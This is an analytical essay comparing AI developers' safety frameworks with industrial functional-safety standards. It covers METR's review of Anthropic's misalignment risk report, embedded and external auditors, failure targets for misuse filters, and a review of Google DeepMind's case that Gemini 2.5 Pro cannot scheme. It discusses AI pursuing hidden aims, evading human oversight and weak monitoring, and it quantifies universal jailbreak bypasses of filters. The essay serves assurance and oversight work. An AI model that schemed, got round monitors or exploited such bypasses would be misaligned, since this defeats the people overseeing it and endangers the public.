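METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is the best example so far of an outside check on a developer's reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that people don't want) was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

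This difference is important because the next model may be more capable. METR's position was like that of an engineer who finds that a tank is unlikely to overflow because its pumps are still slow, but is not persuaded that the shut-off works. An IEC assessor would probably have recommended qualified acceptance at best, with conditions to meet before anyone installed faster pumps.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

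The review doesn't bind Anthropic. Anthropic had not yet announced that it had met the research threshold, so the review seems to have gone beyond the policy's minimum, unless the trust requested it.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways of examining how models work.

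| Assessor | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Independent publication, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
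| Assessor under IEC 61508 | Everyone involved, and all relevant information and equipment | Clause 8 requires a recommendation to the company, not a public report |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what clause 8 requires. The AI assessors' right to publish goes beyond the clause, and it matters more for AI because publishing an objection is the main way these assessors can put pressure on a company. OpenAI's agreed scopes are a more serious limitation. If the scope excludes the security of the model's weights, for example, an assessor may do excellent work without examining the weakest part of the company's case.

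Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR's staff have access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

Working inside a company can also weaken independence. Intertek's warning about assessors who become part of the project team applies here, even though METR's staff have a different employer. Assessors who share an office and a chat system with a company's staff for a year may start to take the company's assumptions for granted. Rotating the assessors would help, as would a cooling-off period before they can join the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

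### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of frontier developers by outside experts with secure access to private information. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade them. The last column below adds a possible pairing with capability tiers, which isn't part of the proposal.

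| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible in January 2026? | Possible capability tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice | Below OpenAI's High |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal | High, or models that need ASL-3 protections |
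| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted across its systems, processes and risks | No | Critical, or automated research |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No | Critical, or automated research |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. This ties assurance only loosely to capability, because the level depends on a company's position in the field rather than on a capability threshold. METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2.

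Under the IEC's Clause 8, every assessor has full access, and the required degree of independence varies. AALs instead differ in how deeply the auditor can look, and all of them require independence. Someone with no ties to a company, but no access beyond its public chatbot, might be independent enough for SIL 4 and still unable to offer much assurance.

AALs also grade the audit rather than the company. An AAL-4 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. If companies start to advertise themselves as "AAL-3", they will repeat the confusion over controllers labelled with a SIL.

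A rule could require a certain AAL for each capability tier, as IEC requires a certain assessor for each SIL. The principle seems right, since a mistake about a Critical model would do far more harm than a mistake about a weaker one. But for the top tier, the rule would require audits that nobody can yet perform. OpenAI released a Critical model in September 2026, eight months after Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet achievable. A strict rule would have delayed that release until auditors could do the required audit. A looser rule could allow release after an AAL-2 audit if the developer publicly disclosed how much the auditors had accepted without checking.

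The pairing would also be circular if the developer chose the tier. A company that underestimated its model would get a shallower audit, which would be less likely to reveal the mistake. Following ISO's treatment of hazard analysis could avoid this problem. Auditors would always examine the tier decision at the highest feasible level, and only the depth of the safeguards audit would depend on the tier.

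AALs are also hard to match to tiers because an AAL describes an audit of a company, while a tier describes one model's ability in one area. Under IEC's rule for a similar mismatch, the safety function with the highest SIL determines the assessor for the whole system. By the same rule, a developer with one Critical model would need the deepest audit of everything that protects that model, including security controls that also protect weaker models.

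Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes frontier AI auditing, and the proposal's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits. Brundage and his co-authors know more than almost anyone about what auditors can do today, so their view that the upper levels aren't feasible deserves weight. Their case for more auditing warrants a little more scepticism, although the paper does call for a body to oversee the auditors.

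### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety and security chapter agree to test their models and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

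A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

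After release, developers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. These versions are especially useful for judging a model's tier, because refusals to answer dangerous questions may make a model appear less capable than it is.

The Code makes outside testing the default, which neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework does. But the evaluators mainly supply evidence, and the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for safer models also depends on a comparison that the developer makes first. The European Commission, as regulator, has more power than the evaluators because the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

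### Expertise, secrecy and speed

Developers say, fairly, that few outsiders can do this work. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own, and the Code allows for the same problem with its exception for failed searches. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its blind spots could affect the checks on two leading developers.

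Scarce expertise is a reason to begin with small audits and train more people, but it doesn't show that self-assessment is good enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation knows enough about security, biology and model testing together. Another partial answer, based on the IEC's note about in-house organisations, is that a developer could set up an assessment unit with its own budget and managers, outside the chain of command for releases. Such a unit would have the knowledge that outsiders lack, but its staff would still own shares in the company, and the public would have less reason to believe its findings.

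Secrecy is a much better reason to limit what assessors publish than what they see. Publishing a full account of how a model's filters work would help attackers, and publishing details of training methods would help competitors. But companies already open their records to financial auditors and let hired hackers attack their networks, under strict contracts. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. The summarising system would itself need checking, especially if it were the model under audit. Clause 8 already covers this by extending the assessment to the tools that assessors and engineers use.

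Getting candid answers is harder than getting access. The 61508 Association describes assessment as collaborative and advises assessors who meet a defensive reaction to be less critical and more understanding. That may be good advice at a chemical works, where a fire would destroy the operator's own tank. But an AI developer may have billions of dollars depending on a release date, and most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. This is presumably why auditors must rule out deception at the highest AAL, which clause 8 does not require.

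The most practical objection to outside review is speed. METR's October review concerned a claim about July, and OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. An outside review that began only after the rating could not have finished before the release. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. Matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, would get periodic deep reviews. New models and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

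Engineers also repeat their assessments, but less often. Sammarco and Fries strongly recommend a follow-up every six months for mining systems at SIL 3, a period in which a frontier AI developer may release several models. They also treat a change in how a mine uses its equipment as a possible reason for redesign and new tests.

Assessors already working inside the company can examine tests as they happen, so their recommendation could be ready when the company makes its decision. If they need longer, the company can wait. Anthropic's six-week pause in releases is longer than the 30 days its policy gives outside reviewers.

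## Can integrity targets and capability tiers be combined?

Integrity targets and capability tiers can be combined up to a point. A developer can use a capability threshold to identify the hazard and then set a reliability target for each safeguard, much as the operator of the storage tank did for the shut-off. But the arithmetic assumes that the safeguard's failures are independent, and someone who finds a way around a filter can share it with others, so one failure can lead to many. Other proposals grade AI by how people use it, attach limits or scores to capability levels, or base the required strength of the safety argument on those levels. For general-purpose models, any of these approaches must handle deliberate misuse, uses nobody has listed, and failures that share a cause.

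### A reliability target for a filter

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold for help with chemical weapons, and its developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse it. Suppose also that one attempt in 1,000 would end in harm if nothing blocked it, and that society will tolerate 0.005 such harms a year, or one in 200 years. (All these figures are illustrative.) Without a filter, there would be about one harm a year, so the share of attempts on which the filter may fail is at most

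0.005 ÷ (1,000 × 0.001) = 0.005

or 5 in 1,000. In the IEC's table for probability on demand, that is in the range for SIL 2.

Unlike a tier, this target is a number the developer can test against. If the filter blocks all of 600 representative attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it meets the target. Current safeguards may fall well short. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, so about 85 in 1,000 got through, 17 times as many as this target allows. The comparison is rough, because testers choose difficult requests and Astra has monitors as well as refusals. The target also depends on the estimates used to set it. If there were really 10,000 attempts a year, the filter would have to be ten times better.

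This filter matches SIL 2 only numerically, because it would act nearly three times a day and so fall under the IEC's hourly limits. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that these limits are stricter by a factor of 10,000. Five failures a year is one in about 1,750 hours, whereas even SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. Aviation's scale includes less strict levels, and the filter would meet its level D, which *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* puts at roughly one failure in 1,000 hours. A developer would do better to publish the failure probability without a SIL, because claiming a SIL would also imply that the developer had followed the IEC's development techniques.

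### When one bypass works for everyone

The calculation treats the five failures as scattered at random among the year's attempts. Suppose someone publishes a bypass that works every time, and the developer takes 30 days to block it. About 82 of the 1,000 attempts would fall within that period. If they all used the bypass, the expected harm would be 0.082, more than 16 times the tolerable rate for a whole year, even though the filter had passed its test. The figure could be higher, because news of the bypass might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

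A second filter, like a second shut-off on the tank, helps much less than it would if the two failed independently. With independent failures, two filters that each failed on 7% of attempts would meet the target (0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.005), but a trick that defeats one may well defeat the other.

A filter with a universal bypass is useless until someone finds and fixes the problem, like a valve that has stuck between tests. To let through no more than five attempts a year, the filter in the example could have a working bypass for at most 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, even if it never failed in any other way. If attackers found four such bypasses a year, the developer would have to close each within about 11 hours.

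A developer could therefore set one target for isolated failures and another for the time it takes to find and close a bypass. Regular automated searches for jailbreaks, like those Anthropic's internal system makes possible, would serve the same purpose as the valve test. The time target is harder to verify because an attacker may keep a bypass secret and the search may miss it.

Limiting access makes the calculation less sensitive to shared bypasses. If vetting reduced the serious attempts from 1,000 to 50 a year, the filter could fail on one in ten without exceeding the limit. A universal bypass lasting 30 days would let through about four attempts, with an expected harm of 0.004, which is just within the limit. But people who get past the vetting may be unusually capable, so more than one in 1,000 of their attempts might succeed.

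The developer could also reduce the hazard itself. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing a model's training to limit its abilities with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If this halved the chance that an unblocked attempt caused harm, it would halve the harm from a shared bypass as well as from isolated failures. A more accurate filter would not reduce the harm from a bypass that defeats it completely.

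### Grading AI by how people use it

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI into classes I to III and also has a scale for how engineers use the AI. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical Indian edition of the report, combines the two scales in an example table. In the table, engineers can apply the ideas of existing safety standards to class I AI at every usage level.

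| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but can't make decisions automatically, for example in diagnostics | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B1 | Only helps to develop the system, but the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
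| B2 | Only helps to develop the system, and the function can't make decisions automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it must act | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because engineers have kept the two separate | Existing standards | Existing standards |

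The chemical-weapons filter decides by itself whether to block an answer, so it would be at level A1. Its classifier is a trained model, so it would probably be in class II at best, and in class III if it is a large language model. For class III, the table lists no way to show that the filter is dependable enough. Railways are similarly cautious. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* explains that they don't currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, because an error could kill people.

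Level D is more promising for the hospital that uses a model to suggest drug doses. If an ordinary program blocks every dose above a fixed limit, and the model can't alter or bypass the program, engineers can give the program a SIL and leave the model without one. Misuse is harder to handle this way, because no simple rule separates dangerous chemistry from the rest. But some safeguards against misuse, such as identity checks and request limits, are ordinary software that engineers could assess under existing standards.

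The table doesn't help with unknown uses, because engineers must know what the AI is for before they can choose a usage level. It is also only guidance, because technical reports can't contain requirements. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, could contain them because it will be a technical specification.

### Integrity levels written for AI

The filter example also shows how Braband and Schäbe's shared failure budget would work. If servers and connections failed on 1 in 1,000 attempts, the budget would allow the classifier to fail on up to 4 more. The method is simple and makes developers count the AI's mistakes along with the hardware's.

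The proposal works only if the errors behave statistically, and Braband and Schäbe describe how they may not. A classifier that misclassifies one input near the boundary between two categories may also misclassify many similar inputs. For a filter, these might be thousands of rewordings of one dangerous question, so an attacker who found one would soon find the others. Braband and Schäbe also require all copies of a system to work in similar environments, which is reasonable for train sensors but rules out most general-purpose models.

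Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the practice of selecting safety measures by SIL "can hardly be adopted" for machine learning. They recommend assurance cases, which are structured arguments like safety cases but can also cover properties other than safety. They discussed the idea with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees.

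Others have tried to keep the levels. Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) examined the idea in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a workshop at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. Klüver, Greisbach and Kindermann work backwards from the finished system. Developers enter how fully they have met certain requirements, and a software tool estimates the SIL the system could achieve and explains the result. The tool may help find gaps, but Bishop's objection to SILs for software applies here too, since meeting a list of requirements doesn't establish a failure rate.

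*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal for certifying machine learning, keeps the levels but drops the failure rates. It defines four criticality levels by an application's worst potential impact, including harm to privacy, the environment and ethical values as well as injury. Auditors check every item in a catalogue at or below the chosen level. The scheme covers more kinds of harm than ISO 26262, but it would put nearly every general-purpose model at the top level.

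### Starting from capability

Schemes that start from a model's abilities are better suited to uses nobody has listed, because a developer can at least test for an ability before anyone has found a harmful use for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that frontier AI frameworks have to prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged".

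In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a table that attached legal requirements to Anthropic's original ASLs. The table used training compute as well as the models' abilities as triggers, and redefined ASL-4 around artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as human experts.

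| Level | Compute trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ operations | National approval of a safety plan | National approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ operations | International approval of a safety plan | International certification of a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

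The ASL-3 row combines the two kinds of level most clearly. A model's abilities or training compute would trigger the requirement, and the developer would then have to show that the risk was below a limit set by regulators. This would supply the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues found missing from developers' own frameworks. Authorities would have to approve the assessment wherever people could use the model, so a developer could not just choose the most lenient country. But the table contains no figure for the limit and no method for estimating the risk. A developer that treated filter failures as independent could submit an estimate that was too low, and the authority would have to notice the mistake.

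For ASL-4, the institute required proof instead of a limit on risk, whereas even SIL 4 allows some risk of failure. A valid proof that covered every possible input would rule out a shared bypass. But a proof needs an exact specification, and the institute's list includes alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use. It is hard to see how anyone would specify either mathematically.

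NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes AI models, combines use and capability in a scoring system. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. In the first, NVIDIA gives a model a score from 1 to 5 for each of its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score becomes the model's risk category. A retail model that only detects objects might get 1, while a model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" gets 5 and needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

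Ordinary safeguards don't lower this category, just as internal safety mechanisms don't lower an ASIL. But restricting the model's use can lower the category. A model could move from category 5 to 4 if NVIDIA tested it in a well-defined setting and technically confined it to that setting. This treats unknown uses sensibly, because a developer must remove them before claiming the lower category.

In the second stage, NVIDIA scores each hazard:

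risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arise faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The total therefore runs from 1 to 64.

No factor in the formula measures how many people a hazard harms. A photo app that often deleted a picture permanently, instantly, at random and without anyone noticing would score 64, the maximum. A very unlikely pandemic can score at most 16, however many people it would kill. NVIDIA designed the formula to compare different kinds of risk, including risks to privacy and fairness, but this makes it a poor guide to catastrophes. The published example also gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the factors can produce (the nearest possible score is 48).

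NVIDIA accounts for safeguards by lowering the relevant factor in the score. In the same example, blocking harmful prompts reduces frequency, rate limits slow the onset, and watermarks make the output easier to detect. Together, these lower the score from 49 to 5. Simkin and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards so that the others still work if one fails, but the score makes no allowance for a bypass that defeats several layers at once.

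They also acknowledge that NVIDIA has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. This matters more now than when they wrote. They stated then that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, but NVIDIA (2026) has since released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it calls "frontier-scale", with open weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the filters, so a failure target for those filters would be a poor measure of the risk from such users.

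*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses access restrictions as the safeguard. It sorts systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and full-scale frontier work, according to capability, autonomy, the consequences in the intended field, and declared purpose and safety record. (China's framework similarly considers a system's intelligence together with its setting and scale.) The highest result on any axis decides the tier, so a developer can't lower the tier of a highly capable model by calling it a study aid. Anyone could download models in the lowest tier. Only vetted organisations could use models in the highest tier, through services that record their activity, and the weights would not be published.

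The case for controlling access is strong for the most capable models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing. With a hosted model, the provider can update a filter or withdraw access after someone finds a bypass. Vetting also keeps away researchers and small companies with good reasons to use a model, a drawback that the filter example leaves out. Controlling access doesn't set a tolerable rate of harm, so regulators would still have to decide how much vetting is enough.

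### Using the level to set the strength of the argument

A level can also determine how convincing a safety case must be, without assigning a failure rate to each safeguard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more critical a system is, the more confidence its developer needs in the claim that it is safe. The paper uses Anthropic's original ASL-1 to ASL-5 as the scale of criticality. At the lower levels, it may be enough to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For more capable models, the developer would have to argue that controls prevent the model from causing harm, or that people can trust it not to. Capability thresholds could now serve as the scale instead.

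Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes. A developer might have little confidence in the claim that a model poses no cyber risk, but much more in a weaker claim, for example that the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%. Similarly, a developer that reports only that a filter fails on 5 in 1,000 attempts has not said how confident it is in that figure.

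High confidence is very hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. By the same reasoning, to be 99.9% confident in a case with 50 parts, the developer could allow a doubt of only about 1 in 50,000 in each. Barrett and colleagues note that using several different arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively.

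The numbers are probably more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether to release a model. One of the paper's illustrative claims is that a developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the argument, such as evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The same doubt would apply to a developer's promise to close every bypass within 11 hours. Searching for defeaters is a good way to expose such weaknesses before an attacker does.

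In their BIG argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), Habli and colleagues at York expect more detail and evidence when a system or its setting is more critical, novel or uncertain. Unlike an ASIL, this approach would require a fuller argument for a new frontier model than for a familiar program with the same job, even if a mistake by either would do the same harm.

The BIG argument also makes the developer's argument about a general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards one part of an argument about the whole system, alongside parts on engineering and ethics. For the hospital, the developer might supply evidence about the model's errors and its resistance to misuse, while the supplier explains how the dose limit and the nurse catch mistakes. The model then doesn't need a single grade for every use. Some product builders still won't consider misuse, so the developer's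 part would have to be strong enough for the least careful of them.

In one recent case, outsiders used something like an ASIL to decide how much rigour to expect from an AI developer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months. Google DeepMind had not published a rating of how critical the system was, so they made their own:

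- Severity was high, because the argument concerned severe harm.
- Exposure could be high, because "internal deployment" might mean use across Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.
- Controllability was uncertain, because the model might get round human oversight.

The reviewers concluded that the system needed rigorous safety engineering and that the published case fell short. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also warned that copies of an AI system are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. Google DeepMind may have meant the case as research rather than the basis for a release,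 which would make some of the gaps less serious. The review still shows that engineers can use severity, exposure and controllability to set the standard of evidence without working out an ASIL for the model.

A higher standard of evidence may require different kinds of evidence as well as more of it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by Bloomfield and Rushby, points out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques don't scale up to provide it. A developer therefore can't reach the top level just by running its usual tests more often. Feakins and colleagues would add evidence from the system's whole life, including decisions made before training. They observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that crash-free tests are only part of the case for their safety.

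This approach has weaknesses of its own. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that they can turn into paperwork. An official review raised this criticism after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A company could also write a long argument that only looks rigorous, so the approach depends on capable outsiders who try to break it. (AI Assurance Levels, which grade how deeply auditors can look, could set a minimum for that scrutiny.)

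### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Deliberate misuse | Uses nobody has listed | Failures with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure target for each safeguard | Yes, if someone can estimate the number of attempts | Only if they lead to the harm in the calculation | Only with a further limit on how long a bypass lasts |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Partly, with security as one factor in the classification | No | Partly, by keeping AI separate from safety functions |
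| Braband and Schäbe | No | No | No, because the budget treats errors as random |
| Future of Life Institute, ASL-3 | Yes, within the limit on total risk | Yes, in principle | Only if the assessment includes them |
| Simkin and colleagues | Yes, but without counting victims | Partly, through the top risk category and stress tests | Layers of safeguards, but no allowance for a shared bypass |
| Toh and Jain | Yes, by limiting who has access | Yes, because the declared purpose can't lower the tier | Partly, because providers can withdraw access |
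| Argument whose strength depends on the level | Yes, if the argument covers it | Partly, if reviewers look for new routes to harm | Yes, if reviewers challenge claims of independence |

The failure target and the safety argument work better together than alone. For the chemical-weapons filter, the developer could make four claims: there will be at most 1,000 serious attempts a year, at most one unblocked attempt in 1,000 would cause harm, isolated failures will stay within a stated share of the budget, and shared bypasses will stay within the rest. Reviewers could challenge each claim separately. If the developer were 95% confident in each, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 81% confident in all four. The capability threshold would determine whether 81% was enough.
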